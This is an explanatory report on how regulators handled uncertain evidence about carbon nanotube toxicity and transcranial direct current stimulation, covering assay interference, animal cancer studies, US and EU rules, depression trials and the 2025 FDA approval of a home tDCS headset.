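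The finding does not overturn the main conclusion from 2006. Nanotubes that soak up dye make cells look dead, so this error could not have produced the WST-1 result, which showed no toxicity. Nanotubes left floating in the liquid could have produced it, because they absorb light and can add to the reading. But three of the other checks either did not depend on measuring formazan colour or agreed with WST-1 using a different method.

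### How many studies checked for interference

A laboratory can check for this problem by running the test with the nanomaterial but without cells. Ong, MacCormack and colleagues (2014), in *Widespread Nanoparticle-Assay Interference*, examined how often researchers did so. They took the first 200 results of a literature search for 2010 and repeated the search for 2012. Among the papers that used tests based on colour or fluorescence, about 95 percent from 2010 and 90 percent from 2012 reported no control for interference.

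El Yamani and colleagues put the figure at more than 90 percent of papers published up to 2014, citing Ong's survey. That survey sampled only 2010 and 2012, so the number is best read as an estimate for those years and that family of tests. A result without the control may still be right, but readers and regulators cannot tell.

Practice has improved since. *Nanoparticle-induced interference with common in vitro assays* (Singh, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of papers without such controls fell to about 45 percent by 2021 to 2024. But Suni and colleagues counted published studies of carbon nanomaterials and found that use of MTT, the test with the best-known fault, rose more than eightfold between 2008 and 2023, while the alternatives stayed fairly rare.

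Interference can also hide real harm, and the error can be large. When Ong and colleagues ran a related test, MTS, on wells that contained particles but no cells, one kind of organic nanotube gave a reading equivalent to about 1,100 living cells. In a study that Singh and colleagues reviewed, gold particles raised the MTT signal by roughly 500 percent. Discarding suspect findings of toxicity while keeping the reassuring results would therefore have biased the evidence towards safety.

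Even a control without cells can give a misleading result. Ong and colleagues found that adding protein, which any real sample contains, sometimes removed the interference and sometimes created it. It is safer to confirm the result with a test that works on a different principle, such as counting cells individually. Singh and colleagues recommend using both the cell-free control and a second test.

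### Long, stiff nanotubes and the comparison with asbestos

Cell tests gave conflicting results, but animal experiments kept finding damage. *Nano World* reported that inhaled nanotubes had caused masses of inflamed tissue in mice and rats. Ken Donaldson, a particle toxicologist in Edinburgh, suggested that clumps of nanotubes might block the air spaces of a lung without harming cells in a dish. He wanted tests to check whether nanotubes make cells release inflammatory molecules, which a count of dead cells would miss.

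Donaldson's group was also interested in shape, because some nanotubes are as long and needle-like as asbestos fibres. Long asbestos fibres cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane that lines the chest and abdomen, while short ones have little effect. Immune cells normally engulf foreign particles, but a cell cannot fully engulf a fibre longer than itself, and it keeps releasing chemicals that inflame the surrounding tissue.

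In 2008 Craig Poland and his colleagues at the University of Edinburgh used mice to test whether carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos. They injected two samples of long nanotubes and two of short ones into the animals' abdomens, and gave other mice long or short asbestos (Yong, 2008, *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*). Long nanotubes and long asbestos both caused strong inflammation and granulomas, which are scar-like clumps of immune cells. Short nanotubes did not have these effects. Including both lengths of asbestos made this a much better experiment than most of the cell studies, because it showed that the method could tell a dangerous fibre from a less dangerous one.

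Poland's study had obvious limits. Injection bypasses the route from the air to the lining of the lung, and the mice developed inflammation, not cancer. Other researchers addressed the question of cancer at about the same time, and *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* sets their results beside Poland's.

| Nanotubes injected | Animals and dose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long multi-walled (Poland) | Ordinary mice, 0.05 mg each | Inflammation and granulomas after a week |
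| Multi-walled | Mice bred to be prone to cancer, 3 mg each | Mesothelioma |
| Multi-walled | Rats, 0.24 mg each | Mesothelioma after 40 weeks |
| Multi-walled, shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre | Rats, 2 to 20 mg each | No mesothelioma after two years |

The rats that stayed free of mesothelioma had received at least eight times as much material as the rats that developed it. The experiments differed in other ways, including the injection site, but the asbestos comparison predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if the weight of carbon determines the risk. Critics objected that the 3 milligram dose in mice was unrealistically high. *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* partly addresses this objection. Researchers gave groups of 20 cancer-prone mice much smaller doses and followed them for a year. Mesothelioma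 appeared in 19 mice at 0.3 milligrams and killed 17 at 0.03 milligrams and 4 at 0.003 milligrams. Pathologists found these tumours in the animals' tissue, so no dye could have produced them.

Shape also distinguishes nanotubes from other forms of carbon. According to *Carcinogenicity assessment*, the most dangerous fibres are roughly 5 to 20 micrometres long and about 100 nanometres thick. It describes an experiment that used fullerenes, tiny carbon spheres, as the harmless comparison. In a two-year study of 500 rats, Rittinghausen, Hackbarth and colleagues (2014) compared four types of multi-walled nanotube and found that the straighter types produced tumours earlier and more often (*The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection*).

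It took longer to establish whether inhaled nanotubes reach the part of the lung where asbestos collects. James Bonner's team at North Carolina State University found that they did in mice. Bonner told *Chemistry World* ("Carbon nanotubes found to accumulate in the same region of the lungs") that there was "no evidence of cancer" at that point. Researchers at the Japan Bioassay Research Center later had rats breathe MWCNT-7, a thick, stiff multi-walled nanotube, for two years. In 2016 they reported lung cancers in male rats at 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre of air and in both sexes at 2 milligrams, but no mesothelioma.

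The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, judged the evidence before the Japanese result appeared. IARC's *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017) classified MWCNT-7 as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B), based on evidence from animals. It placed every other nanotube, including all single-walled ones, in Group 3, which means that the evidence did not allow a classification, not that they were found safe. The evidence from people was inadequate for all nanotubes.

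IARC's groups also rank how strong the evidence is, and don't indicate how much exposure would be dangerous. By this stage, officials needed to know which nanotubes a factory handled, how long and stiff they were, and how much of them workers breathed, rather than whether nanotubes in general were toxic. The cell tests that had started the argument did not measure any of these things.

### Calls for a moratorium and voluntary reporting

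Officials could not wait for that evidence. By early 2003 the ETC Group, a small campaign organisation based in Canada, was calling for a halt to the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported to the British government in 2004 and saw no case for a halt. They advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous, and to keep them out of waste streams as far as possible. They also wanted no deliberate release into the environment, for instance to clean up pollution, until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. These measures reduced exposure without stopping production, so they would have cost little if the materials proved harmless.

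The government still needed to know which materials firms were using and what the firms knew about them. Defra, Britain's environment ministry, wrote (2006) that there was "very little evidence" on which to determine the potential risks, so it could not easily say whether existing rules covered them. In September 2006 it launched a two-year scheme under which companies and universities could report what they knew. The minister, Lord Rooker, called it "critical" that as many organisations as possible take part (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*).

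Few organisations reported to Defra's voluntary scheme for nanomaterials. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted nine submissions by May 2008, none of them from the latest quarter. By then Defra had begun to fund a telephone survey to learn more about the companies in the field. CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009) gives the final total as 11, nine from industry and two from universities. Government research did not make up for the missing data. Over five years in the mid-2000s, Britain spent about £10 million on nanoscale measurement and only about £3 million on toxicology and related work.

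The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a similar scheme in January 2008 and promoted it harder. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials. In a second part of the programme, EPA asked firms to sponsor new safety tests, and four agreed.

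EPA judged that the programme "can be considered successful", although it conceded that many gaps in safety data remained. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, disagreed in a 2009 press release, *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data*. It calculated that the submissions covered less than 10 percent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that EPA believed were in commercial production. Even counting all 123 materials, the share would be about 12 percent at most.

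The incentives probably explain much of the shortfall. A company that reported had to use staff time, risk exposing trade secrets and perhaps invite regulation, while a company that didn't report avoided all of this. Another weakness in the design was that the main part of the US programme collected only data that firms already had, at a time when almost nobody checked cell tests for interference. With full participation, EPA would have learned which materials were on the market, but many of the toxicity results would have had the same faults as the published ones.

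### Workplace limits and chemical law in the United States

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency that recommends workplace limits but cannot enforce them, avoided the dispute over cell tests by relying on animal studies. It reviewed 54 such studies of carbon nanotubes and the related carbon nanofibres, of which 44 found lung inflammation, 27 granulomas and 25 scarring. In 2010 NIOSH proposed a limit of 7 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over a working day, but its final recommendation in April 2013 was 1 microgram. TURI's *Endpoints of Concern for Carbon Nanotubes and Fibers*, a table from a Massachusetts institute that helps firms reduce their use of toxic chemicals, also lists 1 microgram for single-walled and multi-walled nanotubes.

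NIOSH chose 1 microgram because its method could not reliably measure less, and it acknowledged that some risk remained at that level. The figure was still far below the legal limit for breathable synthetic graphite dust, the nearest material with its own rule, which is 5 milligrams, or 5,000 times as much. The lowest concentration that gave rats cancer in the Japanese study was 200 times the NIOSH figure.

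NIOSH applied its limit to every type of nanotube because both single-walled and multi-walled ones had damaged animals' lungs. IARC singled out one type. The two decisions are compatible because IARC was judging evidence of cancer, which existed for only one material, while NIOSH was also concerned with inflammation and scarring. An employer can also control dust without knowing the exact shape of every fibre in it.

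EPA used its powers over new chemicals to regulate nanotubes. US law requires a company to notify EPA before it makes a substance that is not on the national inventory. In October 2008 EPA announced that it regarded nanotubes as distinct from graphite and that they could therefore count as new, though a manufacturer might have argued that they were only another form of graphite. EPA could then examine each product and require tests or protective equipment as a condition of making it.

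Such an order binds only the company that applied. To extend its conditions to other firms, EPA issues a significant new use rule, which requires any firm to notify the agency at least 90 days before departing from them. EPA first issued such rules for nanotubes in 2009 but withdrew them after objections. In September 2010 it issued final rules for one multi-walled and one single-walled product. EPA thus made decisions about individual materials without ruling on nanotubes in general. This approach also made the firm that wanted to sell the product pay for testing, which the voluntary scheme had failed to do.

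EPA eventually abandoned voluntary reporting too. A rule published in January 2017 required makers and processors of nanoscale materials to report once what they knew about them, but it did not require new tests.

### European definitions, registration and labels

The European Union began with a definition, because companies must be able to tell whether a law on nanomaterials applies to them. In October 2011 the European Commission recommended counting a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, have one or more dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres. It revised the wording in 2022 but kept the main criteria. Counting by number rather than weight matters because a few large particles can outweigh thousands of tiny ones. The definition covers only size, so a material that meets it may be harmless.

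Since July 2013, cosmetics sold in the EU have had to show "nano" in brackets after any ingredient in nano form, and a similar rule for food took effect in December 2014. The label lets buyers choose, but it does not show whether the ingredient is dangerous, and they may well read it as a warning.

Changes to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, went further. Since January 2020, companies have had to register the "nanoforms" of a substance, describing their size, shape and surface, and provide safety data that apply to them. Data on a powder's coarse form no longer automatically cover its fine form. The amended law also accounts for the limits of a standard safety test. Companies normally check whether a chemical damages genes by exposing bacteria to it, but many nanoparticles cannot get into bacteria, so a negative result may be meaningless. Where the bacterial test is unsuitable, the law requires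 a test in mammalian cells.

France set up a compulsory register of products in 2013, but the EU did not create a central one. The European Commission instead funded a public information service, the EU Observatory for Nanomaterials, which the European Chemicals Agency runs.

### Titanium dioxide in court

EU officials turned contested evidence into law in the case of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics and sunscreen. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled. The expert committee that advises the European Chemicals Agency agreed in 2017 that it should be classified, but in a lower category, as a suspected carcinogen. The European Commission adopted this classification in October 2019, and from October 2021 it applied to powders in which at least 1 percent of the material consisted of particles small enough to breathe in.

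The main evidence was an experiment in which rats that breathed fine titanium dioxide for two years developed lung tumours. Nobody seriously disputed the tumours, but there was an argument over whether lung overload explained them. Overload occurs when an animal breathes in so much dust that its lungs can no longer clear it. Many dusts that do not dissolve can then cause inflammation and tumours in rats. If the rats' lungs were badly overloaded, the tumours were better evidence of the effects of heavy dust exposure than of a hazard specific to titanium dioxide.

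To judge this, the committee had to estimate how much space the particles took up in the lungs, which is their weight divided by their density. It used the density of a single particle, but fine particles clump together, and the gaps between them make a clump less dense. If clumps are half as dense as solid particles, the same weight fills twice the space and the lungs reach overload at half the dose.

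Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued, and on 23 November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification. It held that the committee had made a manifest error by leaving the clumping out of its calculation. It also held that the law covers only substances with an intrinsic ability to cause cancer, whereas the rats' tumours depended on particles of a certain size and form in a certain quantity. France and the Commission appealed, and on 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed both appeals. The annulment of an EU regulation does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so companies had to apply the classification for nearly four years.

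The General Court's second reason makes it awkward to classify nanotubes. A long nanotube is dangerous because of its shape, and the same carbon in a short tube or a sphere may be far less harmful. Regulators could usefully define such a material by its dimensions from the start, so that the hazard is a property of everything the definition covers.

The judgment did not establish that titanium dioxide dust is safe, and IARC has kept it in Group 2B, the same group as MWCNT-7. The judgment also did not affect the rules on food. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide safe as an additive because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned that use in 2022. Doubt led to a ban in food but defeated the cancer classification because a food additive may stay on the market only if the evidence supports its safety, while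 a cancer classification needs reliable evidence of a hazard, and doubt about one calculation was enough to undermine that evidence.

### Nanomaterial rules in 2025 and 2026

US regulators still work product by product. On 24 July 2026 EPA published a final significant new use rule for another multi-walled nanotube, according to Nanotechnology Now's *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)*. The compulsory reporting rule now brings in very few reports. Nanotechnology Now's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* lists one notification of a nanotube between June 2024 and May 2025. This could mean that few new materials reached the market or that few companies reported them.

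In Europe, the gaps are more in knowledge than in law. *EUON Study Identifies Knowledge Gaps on Nanomaterials Used in Flame Retardants* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a study released by the EU Observatory in September 2026 found important information still missing on this common use. In 2019, IARC's advisers gave multi-walled nanotubes high priority for a new cancer evaluation, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell noted at the time.

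Singh and colleagues conclude that no universal correction for interference exists and that researchers have to validate each combination of material and test separately, so laboratories cannot clear the backlog with one corrected test. A regulator who requests data on a dozen nanoforms therefore also needs a dozen sets of controls, and staff who can judge whether those controls were adequate.

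## Transcranial direct current stimulation: weak evidence and a consumer market

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak electric current through the head from electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have tried using it to sharpen healthy people's thinking and to treat illnesses such as depression. As with early gene therapy, the dispute is mainly over whether it helps. But gene therapy needs a laboratory and a hospital, while *From speculation to regulation* (Rethwilm, Litschel et al., 2026) reports that a hobbyist can build a stimulator for as little as €50. Companies also sell headsets for improving concentration, mood or sleep. Regulators therefore had to deal with a product that people could already use at home, without a doctor, before anyone had shown that it worked.

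### How a current through the scalp could change the brain

Most devices deliver 1 to 3 milliamperes (mA), roughly a thousandth of what a phone charger supplies. *Sex Does Matter!* (Chmiel, Stępień-Słodkowska et al., 2026) describes the usual explanation of how this could affect the brain. Nerve cells maintain a voltage across their outer membrane and fire when it crosses a threshold. Near the positive electrode the current nudges the voltage towards the threshold, so cells fire more easily, and near the negative electrode it tends to do the opposite. The current alone is too weak to make a resting cell fire. Over repeated sessions it may also strengthen or weaken the connections between cells, which would explain how half-hour sessions could have lasting effects.

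Michael Nitsche and Walter Paulus revived interest in the technique with an experiment in 2000. They stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement, then used a magnetic pulse to make a hand muscle twitch. The pulse produced a larger twitch after stimulation with the positive electrode over that area, and a smaller one after stimulation with the negative electrode there. The current had evidently changed something in the brain, but a larger twitch is only a surrogate for what users want, such as a better memory or relief from depression.

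Other researchers doubted that enough current reaches the brain. The skull conducts electricity poorly and the skin conducts it well, so much of the current runs along the scalp between the electrodes. *Direct effects of transcranial electric stimulation on brain circuits in rats and humans* (Vöröslakos, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2018) found that soft tissue and skull blocked about 75 percent of the current in human cadavers. In rats, it took a field of at least 1 millivolt per millimetre to change how neurons fired. *Measurements and models of electric fields in the in vivo human brain* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reported that the field peaked at 0.8 millivolts per millimetre at 2 mA in ten epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

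At a typical dose, then, even the most strongly stimulated part of the brain receives a slightly weaker field than was needed to change firing immediately in the rats. A weaker field might still act slowly over half an hour, as the change in muscle twitches suggests.

In the modelling studies that Chmiel and colleagues reviewed, doubling the current roughly doubled the electric field. But people feel a stronger current more, so trial participants can more easily guess whether they are getting the real treatment. The same setting also produces different fields in different people, because skulls, brain folds and the fluid around the brain vary. Two people with identical headsets may therefore get different doses, and neither can tell from the device how much reached the brain.

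### The dispute over healthy users

Many consumer headsets promise healthy people better thinking. Two 2015 reviews by Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter cast doubt on this promise. For *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations*, they gathered every measure of thinking that at least two research groups had tested in healthy adults after a single session of stimulation. The measures covered language, memory and mental control, including working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Because the experiments varied so much, they pooled the results for each measure in three rounds, relaxing the criteria for which experiments to combine each time. None of their 59 analyses showed a statistically significant effect.

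Their other review covered 30 measures of the brain's and body's physical responses. Only the muscle twitch changed reliably, and the size of that change had shrunk over 14 years of studies. Early studies of a new technique are often small, and journals tend to publish those that happened to find large effects, so a shrinking effect is a reason to suspect that the first estimates were too high.

Critics, including Nitsche and his colleague Andrea Antal, replied that the reviews had pooled studies that put the electrodes in different places, used different currents and stimulated people either before or during a task. If one arrangement improves performance and another worsens it, the average may be close to zero even though both have an effect. Some of the analyses also included few experiments, so they could easily miss a modest benefit. Chmiel and colleagues cite a later analysis in which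 effects were more reliable on some language measures than on thinking in general, and they regard this variability as a basic feature of the technique.

The critics have a good point about averages, but it does not support consumer headsets. If the effect depends on electrode position, current, anatomy, task and state of mind, a benefit in one laboratory gives a buyer little reason to expect the same benefit at home. This dependence also makes the claim hard to disprove, since a supporter can blame the conditions for any failed experiment. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the right conditions in advance and then testing them.

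In *No evidential value in samples of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) studies of cognition and working memory* (2017), Jared Medina and Samuel Cason examined the p-values of published positive results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if the treatment does nothing, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When a treatment does nothing, significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so about half fall below 0.025. When the effect is real and each study has an 80 percent chance of detecting it, about 89 percent fall below 0.025.

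Medina and Cason did not find this concentration of low p-values in studies of either thinking in general or working memory. The published positive results looked much like what chance would produce if researchers reported mainly significant results. Very small studies of a weak but real effect could look similar, so the analysis does not prove that tDCS does nothing. But it does mean that the number of positive papers, which supporters often cite, is poor evidence that tDCS works.

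The reviews by Horvath and his colleagues covered only single sessions, so they don't show whether using a headset every day for months has an effect. The sellers of these headsets claim it does, so the burden of proof is on them, and so far they have little evidence.

### Sham-controlled trials in depression

In depression trials, patients receive many sessions over several weeks, and trained interviewers usually rate their symptoms. The Hamilton scale (HDRS-17) runs from 0 to 52 and the Montgomery-Åsberg scale (MADRS) from 0 to 60, and higher scores mean worse depression. For the sham treatment, the device typically turns the current on for less than a minute, long enough to make the skin tingle, and then turns it off.

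The most encouraging early trials came from André Brunoni's group in São Paulo. In *The Sertraline vs Electrical Current Therapy for Treating Depression Clinical Study* (2013), Brunoni, Valiengo and colleagues gave patients tDCS, the antidepressant sertraline, both or neither. *Trial of Electrical Direct-Current Therapy versus Escitalopram for Depression* (Brunoni, Moffa and colleagues, 2017) compared tDCS with another antidepressant. In Germany, the DepressionDC trial (Burkhardt, Kumpf and colleagues, 2023) tested tDCS at several hospitals as an addition to antidepressants. In two later trials, PSYLECT in Brazil and Empower in Britain and the United States, patients used the same headset, the Flow FL-100, at home. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) describes both.

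| Trial | Patients and design | Advantage of tDCS over sham |
|---|---|---|
| Brunoni and colleagues, 2013 | 120 patients not on antidepressants, six weeks | 5.6 points on MADRS |
| Brunoni and colleagues, 2017 | 245 patients, ten weeks | 3.2 points on HDRS-17 |
| DepressionDC, 2023 | 150 patients already taking an antidepressant, six weeks | 0.3 points on MADRS, not significant |
| PSYLECT, 2024 | 210 patients at home, six weeks | 0.25 standard deviations on HDRS-17, not significant |
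| Empower, 2025 | 173 patients at home, ten weeks | 2.3 points on HDRS-17 |

The 2017 trial compared tDCS with the antidepressant escitalopram as well as with placebo. Patients on escitalopram improved by 11.3 points, those on tDCS by 9.0 and those on placebo by 5.8. The trial tested whether tDCS kept at least half of the drug's advantage over placebo. On average it kept a little more than half, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a smaller share. A doctor could reasonably conclude that tDCS worked better than placebo but probably not as well as a common, cheap drug.

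DepressionDC is the most serious negative result. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.4 points in favour of sham to 2.9 in favour of tDCS. In Empower, tDCS beat sham by 3.6 points on the same scale, which is outside that range. All the DepressionDC patients were taking antidepressants, but this doesn't easily explain the difference, since Empower patients on antidepressants also did better with real stimulation than with sham. Empower lasted four weeks longer, which might be part of the reason.

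The PSYLECT result does not rule out a benefit from tDCS. The researchers split 210 patients into three groups: 64 received tDCS and an internet-based behavioural therapy, 73 received tDCS and a sham version of the therapy, and 73 received sham versions of both. No group did significantly better than another. But the confidence interval for tDCS alone against double sham ran from an advantage of 0.76 standard deviations to a disadvantage of 0.27, so the trial is compatible with no effect and with the effect measured in Empower. The patients also had fewer sessions than those in Empower, with 21 over six weeks compared with 36 over ten weeks.

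Together, the trials suggest a small average benefit in some settings, but there is real doubt about whether it holds in others. Chmiel and colleagues likewise report that reviews of depression trials commonly describe mixed results and modest benefits.

### The 174-person home trial behind the first US approval

The FDA approved the FL-100, from the Swedish company Flow Neuroscience, on 8 December 2025, following an application submitted on 7 August 2023 (FDA, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, 2025). *US FDA approves home-delivered tDCS for treating depression* (2025), an editorial in a specialist journal, called it the first such approval of a home brain stimulator specifically for depression. The approval covers adults with moderate to severe depression that is not resistant to medication.

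Empower, the trial behind the decision, enrolled 174 people, 115 in Britain and 59 in the United States, and assigned half to real and half to sham stimulation. One person never used the device, which left 173 for the analysis. Staff supervised the first session by video and monitored the rest remotely. Patients wore the headset for 30-minute sessions, five days a week for three weeks and then three days a week for seven weeks. The real device delivered 2 mA throughout, while the sham built up to 1 mA over 30 seconds, faded out over the next 15, and repeated this at the end of the session.

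After ten weeks, patients who received real stimulation had improved by 9.4 points on the Hamilton scale, and those who received sham stimulation had improved by 7.1, about three quarters as much. The 2.3-point difference was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.37 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average treated patient would have done better than about 64 percent of the sham group, compared with 50 percent if stimulation had no effect.

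The response rates look much more impressive. About 54 percent of the treated patients at least halved their score, compared with 27 percent of the sham group. This is partly because patients started at about 19 points, so halving the score meant improving by about 9.5, almost exactly the average improvement in the treated group. A small shift in the average therefore moves many patients across the cut-off. A rough calculation from the averages and the spread of scores gives expected response rates of 49 and 35 percent. The actual gap was about twice as wide, so some patients may have benefited far more than the average suggests, or chance may have widened the gap. Patients' ratings of their quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups.

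FDA had three main doubts about the benefit. The first was whether the 2.3-point difference matters to patients. The company had not specified in advance how large a difference would matter, and experts do not agree on a figure for this scale. FDA therefore wrote that the clinical meaning of the difference "has not been established", but it still took the result as support for a probable benefit.

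The agency also doubted that patients had remained unaware of which device they had. At ten weeks, 78 percent of the treated group guessed that they had real stimulation, as did 59 percent of the sham group. Skin redness, reported by 64 percent of the treated group and 19 percent of the sham group, may have given some patients a clue. In both groups, people who thought they had the real device improved more. Sham patients who thought they had the real device improved by 8.6 points, while treated patients who thought they had the sham improved by 7.2 points.

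Expectation could explain this pattern, but patients answered the question after ten weeks, and those who felt better may have concluded that their device was real. The company recalculated the result as if both groups had guessed "real" equally often, which lowered the difference from 2.5 to 2.1 points among patients with complete data. A second method gave 2.0. The company also ran a separate study of whether people could tell the devices apart. FDA accepted these analyses as adequate. They make it unlikely that the unequal guesses account for the whole difference, but they can't establish what patients believed during the ten weeks before anyone asked them.

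The FDA's third doubt came from conflicting results elsewhere, including PSYLECT. The agency described the overall uncertainty about benefit as moderate but approved the device because it judged the risks to be low. Two patients suffered mild burns after using pads that had dried out, and both resumed treatment within days. Researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the device. The FDA concluded that the benefit, "while modest, is sufficient to outweigh its probable risk". It also noted that home treatment is accessible and gives an alternative to patients who tolerate drugs badly.

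This reasoning is sound for the direct harms, which the agency listed mainly as dry or irritated skin and headaches. But that list does not cover the harm to a patient who uses the headset in place of a more effective treatment. Limiting the approval to people whose depression has not resisted medication does not remove this problem, since they are the people for whom an ordinary antidepressant is most likely to work.

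The duties after approval are mostly about safety. The approval order (FDA, 2025) restricts the headset to prescription use and requires an annual report that includes the number of devices sold, so the agency can compare reports of harm with the number of users. The company must also report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. Unlike a conditional approval, the order does not require another trial to confirm the benefit. The reports will therefore give a clearer estimate of burns per thousand headsets over time, but they may not clarify the 2.3-point difference. *Flow Neuroscience Launches FDA-Approved At-Home tDCS Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder* (Pennic, 2026) reported the US launch in September 2026.

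### Regulation by intended use in the United States

US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use, which regulators infer largely from what the seller says about it. If a company sells equipment to treat depression, the equipment is a medical device and the company must show that it is safe and effective. If another company sells a headset with the same current and electrodes but makes a vaguer claim, such as better "focus" or "wellbeing", it may never submit any evidence to the FDA, even though its product is no safer or more effective.

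On paper, the exemption is narrower than this suggests. The legal definition of a device also includes products intended to affect a function of the body, which could easily cover a headset sold to improve memory. In its 2016 guidance on general wellness products, FDA promised not to examine low-risk ones, but it gave a neurostimulator that claims to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low-risk. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, mainly to give companies more freedom with wearable sensors. Consumer stimulators have still reached buyers without review, because such a rule works only if the agency pursues the sellers.

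MDedge, a medical news service, reported that neither the American Academy of Neurology nor the American Psychiatric Association had practice guidelines for tDCS at home or in clinics. Fins, one of the experts it interviewed, worried that companies were marketing brain stimulation as something other than a medical intervention.

The intended-use rule also affects how much evidence companies produce. Flow had to run a sham-controlled trial because it claimed to treat an illness, and the public can now read the detailed results, including the unfavorable ones. A wellness company does not have to run a trial, and a disappointing one could only hurt its sales. The rule therefore produces the least evidence about wellness claims, which had the least to begin with.

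### The EU's high-risk class for non-medical stimulators

The European Union regulates both medical and non-medical brain stimulators. Its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, also covers certain products with no medical purpose, including equipment that sends currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. Companies could previously sell such equipment under general product safety rules, even when it was technically identical to a medical device. In December 2022 the European Commission placed non-medical brain stimulators in class III, the highest risk class, for which manufacturers must usually carry out clinical investigations. Stimulators with a medical purpose stayed in class IIa or IIb.

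The EU's rules are almost the reverse of the American ones. In the United States, Flow's FL-100 headset is a class III device because it treats depression, while similar wellness headsets are sold without review. In the EU, where Flow has sold the FL-100 for depression since 2019, wellness headsets face the stricter requirements.

One argument for the European approach is that a treatment's benefit to a patient can justify some risk, but a product with no medical purpose has no such benefit. EU law therefore requires these products to pose no risk or only a small one. The Commission also pointed out that people can use them without a health professional. Researchers' strongest criticism was of the evidence for the risk.

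Six member states had asked for the change in July 2022 and supplied five sources on brain stimulation. The Commission's regulation lists 12 possible side effects, including seizures, abnormal brain activity and atypical brain development. Rethwilm and colleagues traced the list to two related publications on the ethics and regulation of cognitive enhancement, which gave the side effects in nearly the same order. Only five of the 12 appeared in the sources in connection with tDCS or magnetic stimulation. The others concerned different techniques, such as training people to control their own brain signals. For atypical brain development, the ethicists had cited a paper on brain injuries that did not study stimulation. Another of the five sources, a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, had concluded that the currents themselves posed little danger.

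Some of the listed risks are real despite the poor sourcing. The sources tied skin irritation to a different kind of stimulator, but redness was the most common complaint among treated patients in Empower. Seizures are a recognized but rare risk of magnetic stimulation, which uses a much stronger field. By listing the risks of both techniques together, the Commission made tDCS look more dangerous than the evidence supports. It also did not say how likely any of the effects were.

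A neuroscience company complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. In November 2023 the Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* found that the Commission had checked whether the sources matched the member states' request, but not whether they reflected current science. Most of the sources dated from 2013 and 2014, although the law requires "new scientific evidence" for a reclassification. The Commission replied that it was not a scientific body and had to rely on national experts. The Ombudsman considered that the Commission should still have checked.

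The consultation had not made up for this. The Commission invited comments for four weeks in summer 2022 without publishing the list of sources. According to the company, only four of the 21 responses concerned brain stimulation, all four were highly critical, and the Commission changed nothing. The Ombudsman agreed that publishing the sources would have allowed experts to assess them. *The new regulation of non-medical neurotechnologies in the European Union* (2024) observed that the EU had addressed a controversial subject "without much attention".

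### Researchers' protests and the position in 2026

In *The consequences of the new European reclassification of non-invasive brain stimulation devices* (2024), the brain stimulation researchers Antal, Ganho-Ávila and colleagues called the new rules an existential threat to research and treatment in their field. *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence* (2025), a letter to the field's main journal, disputed the evidence behind the decision. These researchers have an interest in cheap, easily available equipment, and the company that complained to the Ombudsman makes such equipment. But anyone can check their central criticism by reading the five sources.

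The company told the Ombudsman that it did not object to strict rules for non-medical use. Its main concern was that officials would apply the listed risks to treatment and research as well. Some of the damage it feared has happened. Rethwilm and colleagues describe an ethics committee that stopped voting on all brain stimulation research, including research with medical devices, after reading the list of side effects. Others assumed, contrary to EU guidance, that every study with such a device now had to follow the rules for clinical investigations.

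After the Ombudsman's intervention, the Commission asked its scientific committee on health and environmental risks in March 2024 to review the evidence. After assessing 907 publications, the committee issued a preliminary opinion that electrical and magnetic stimulation are generally safe under established protocols, with mostly mild and temporary side effects. It found no evidence of lasting harm under standard conditions, but considered the effects of frequent long-term use uncertain. The *Public consultation* notice adds that information on non-medical use is limited and that unsupervised home use of do-it-yourself tDCS devices is a concern. Evidence from supervised clinics can't resolve that concern, because people at home may use the device more often, for longer or with dried-out pads.

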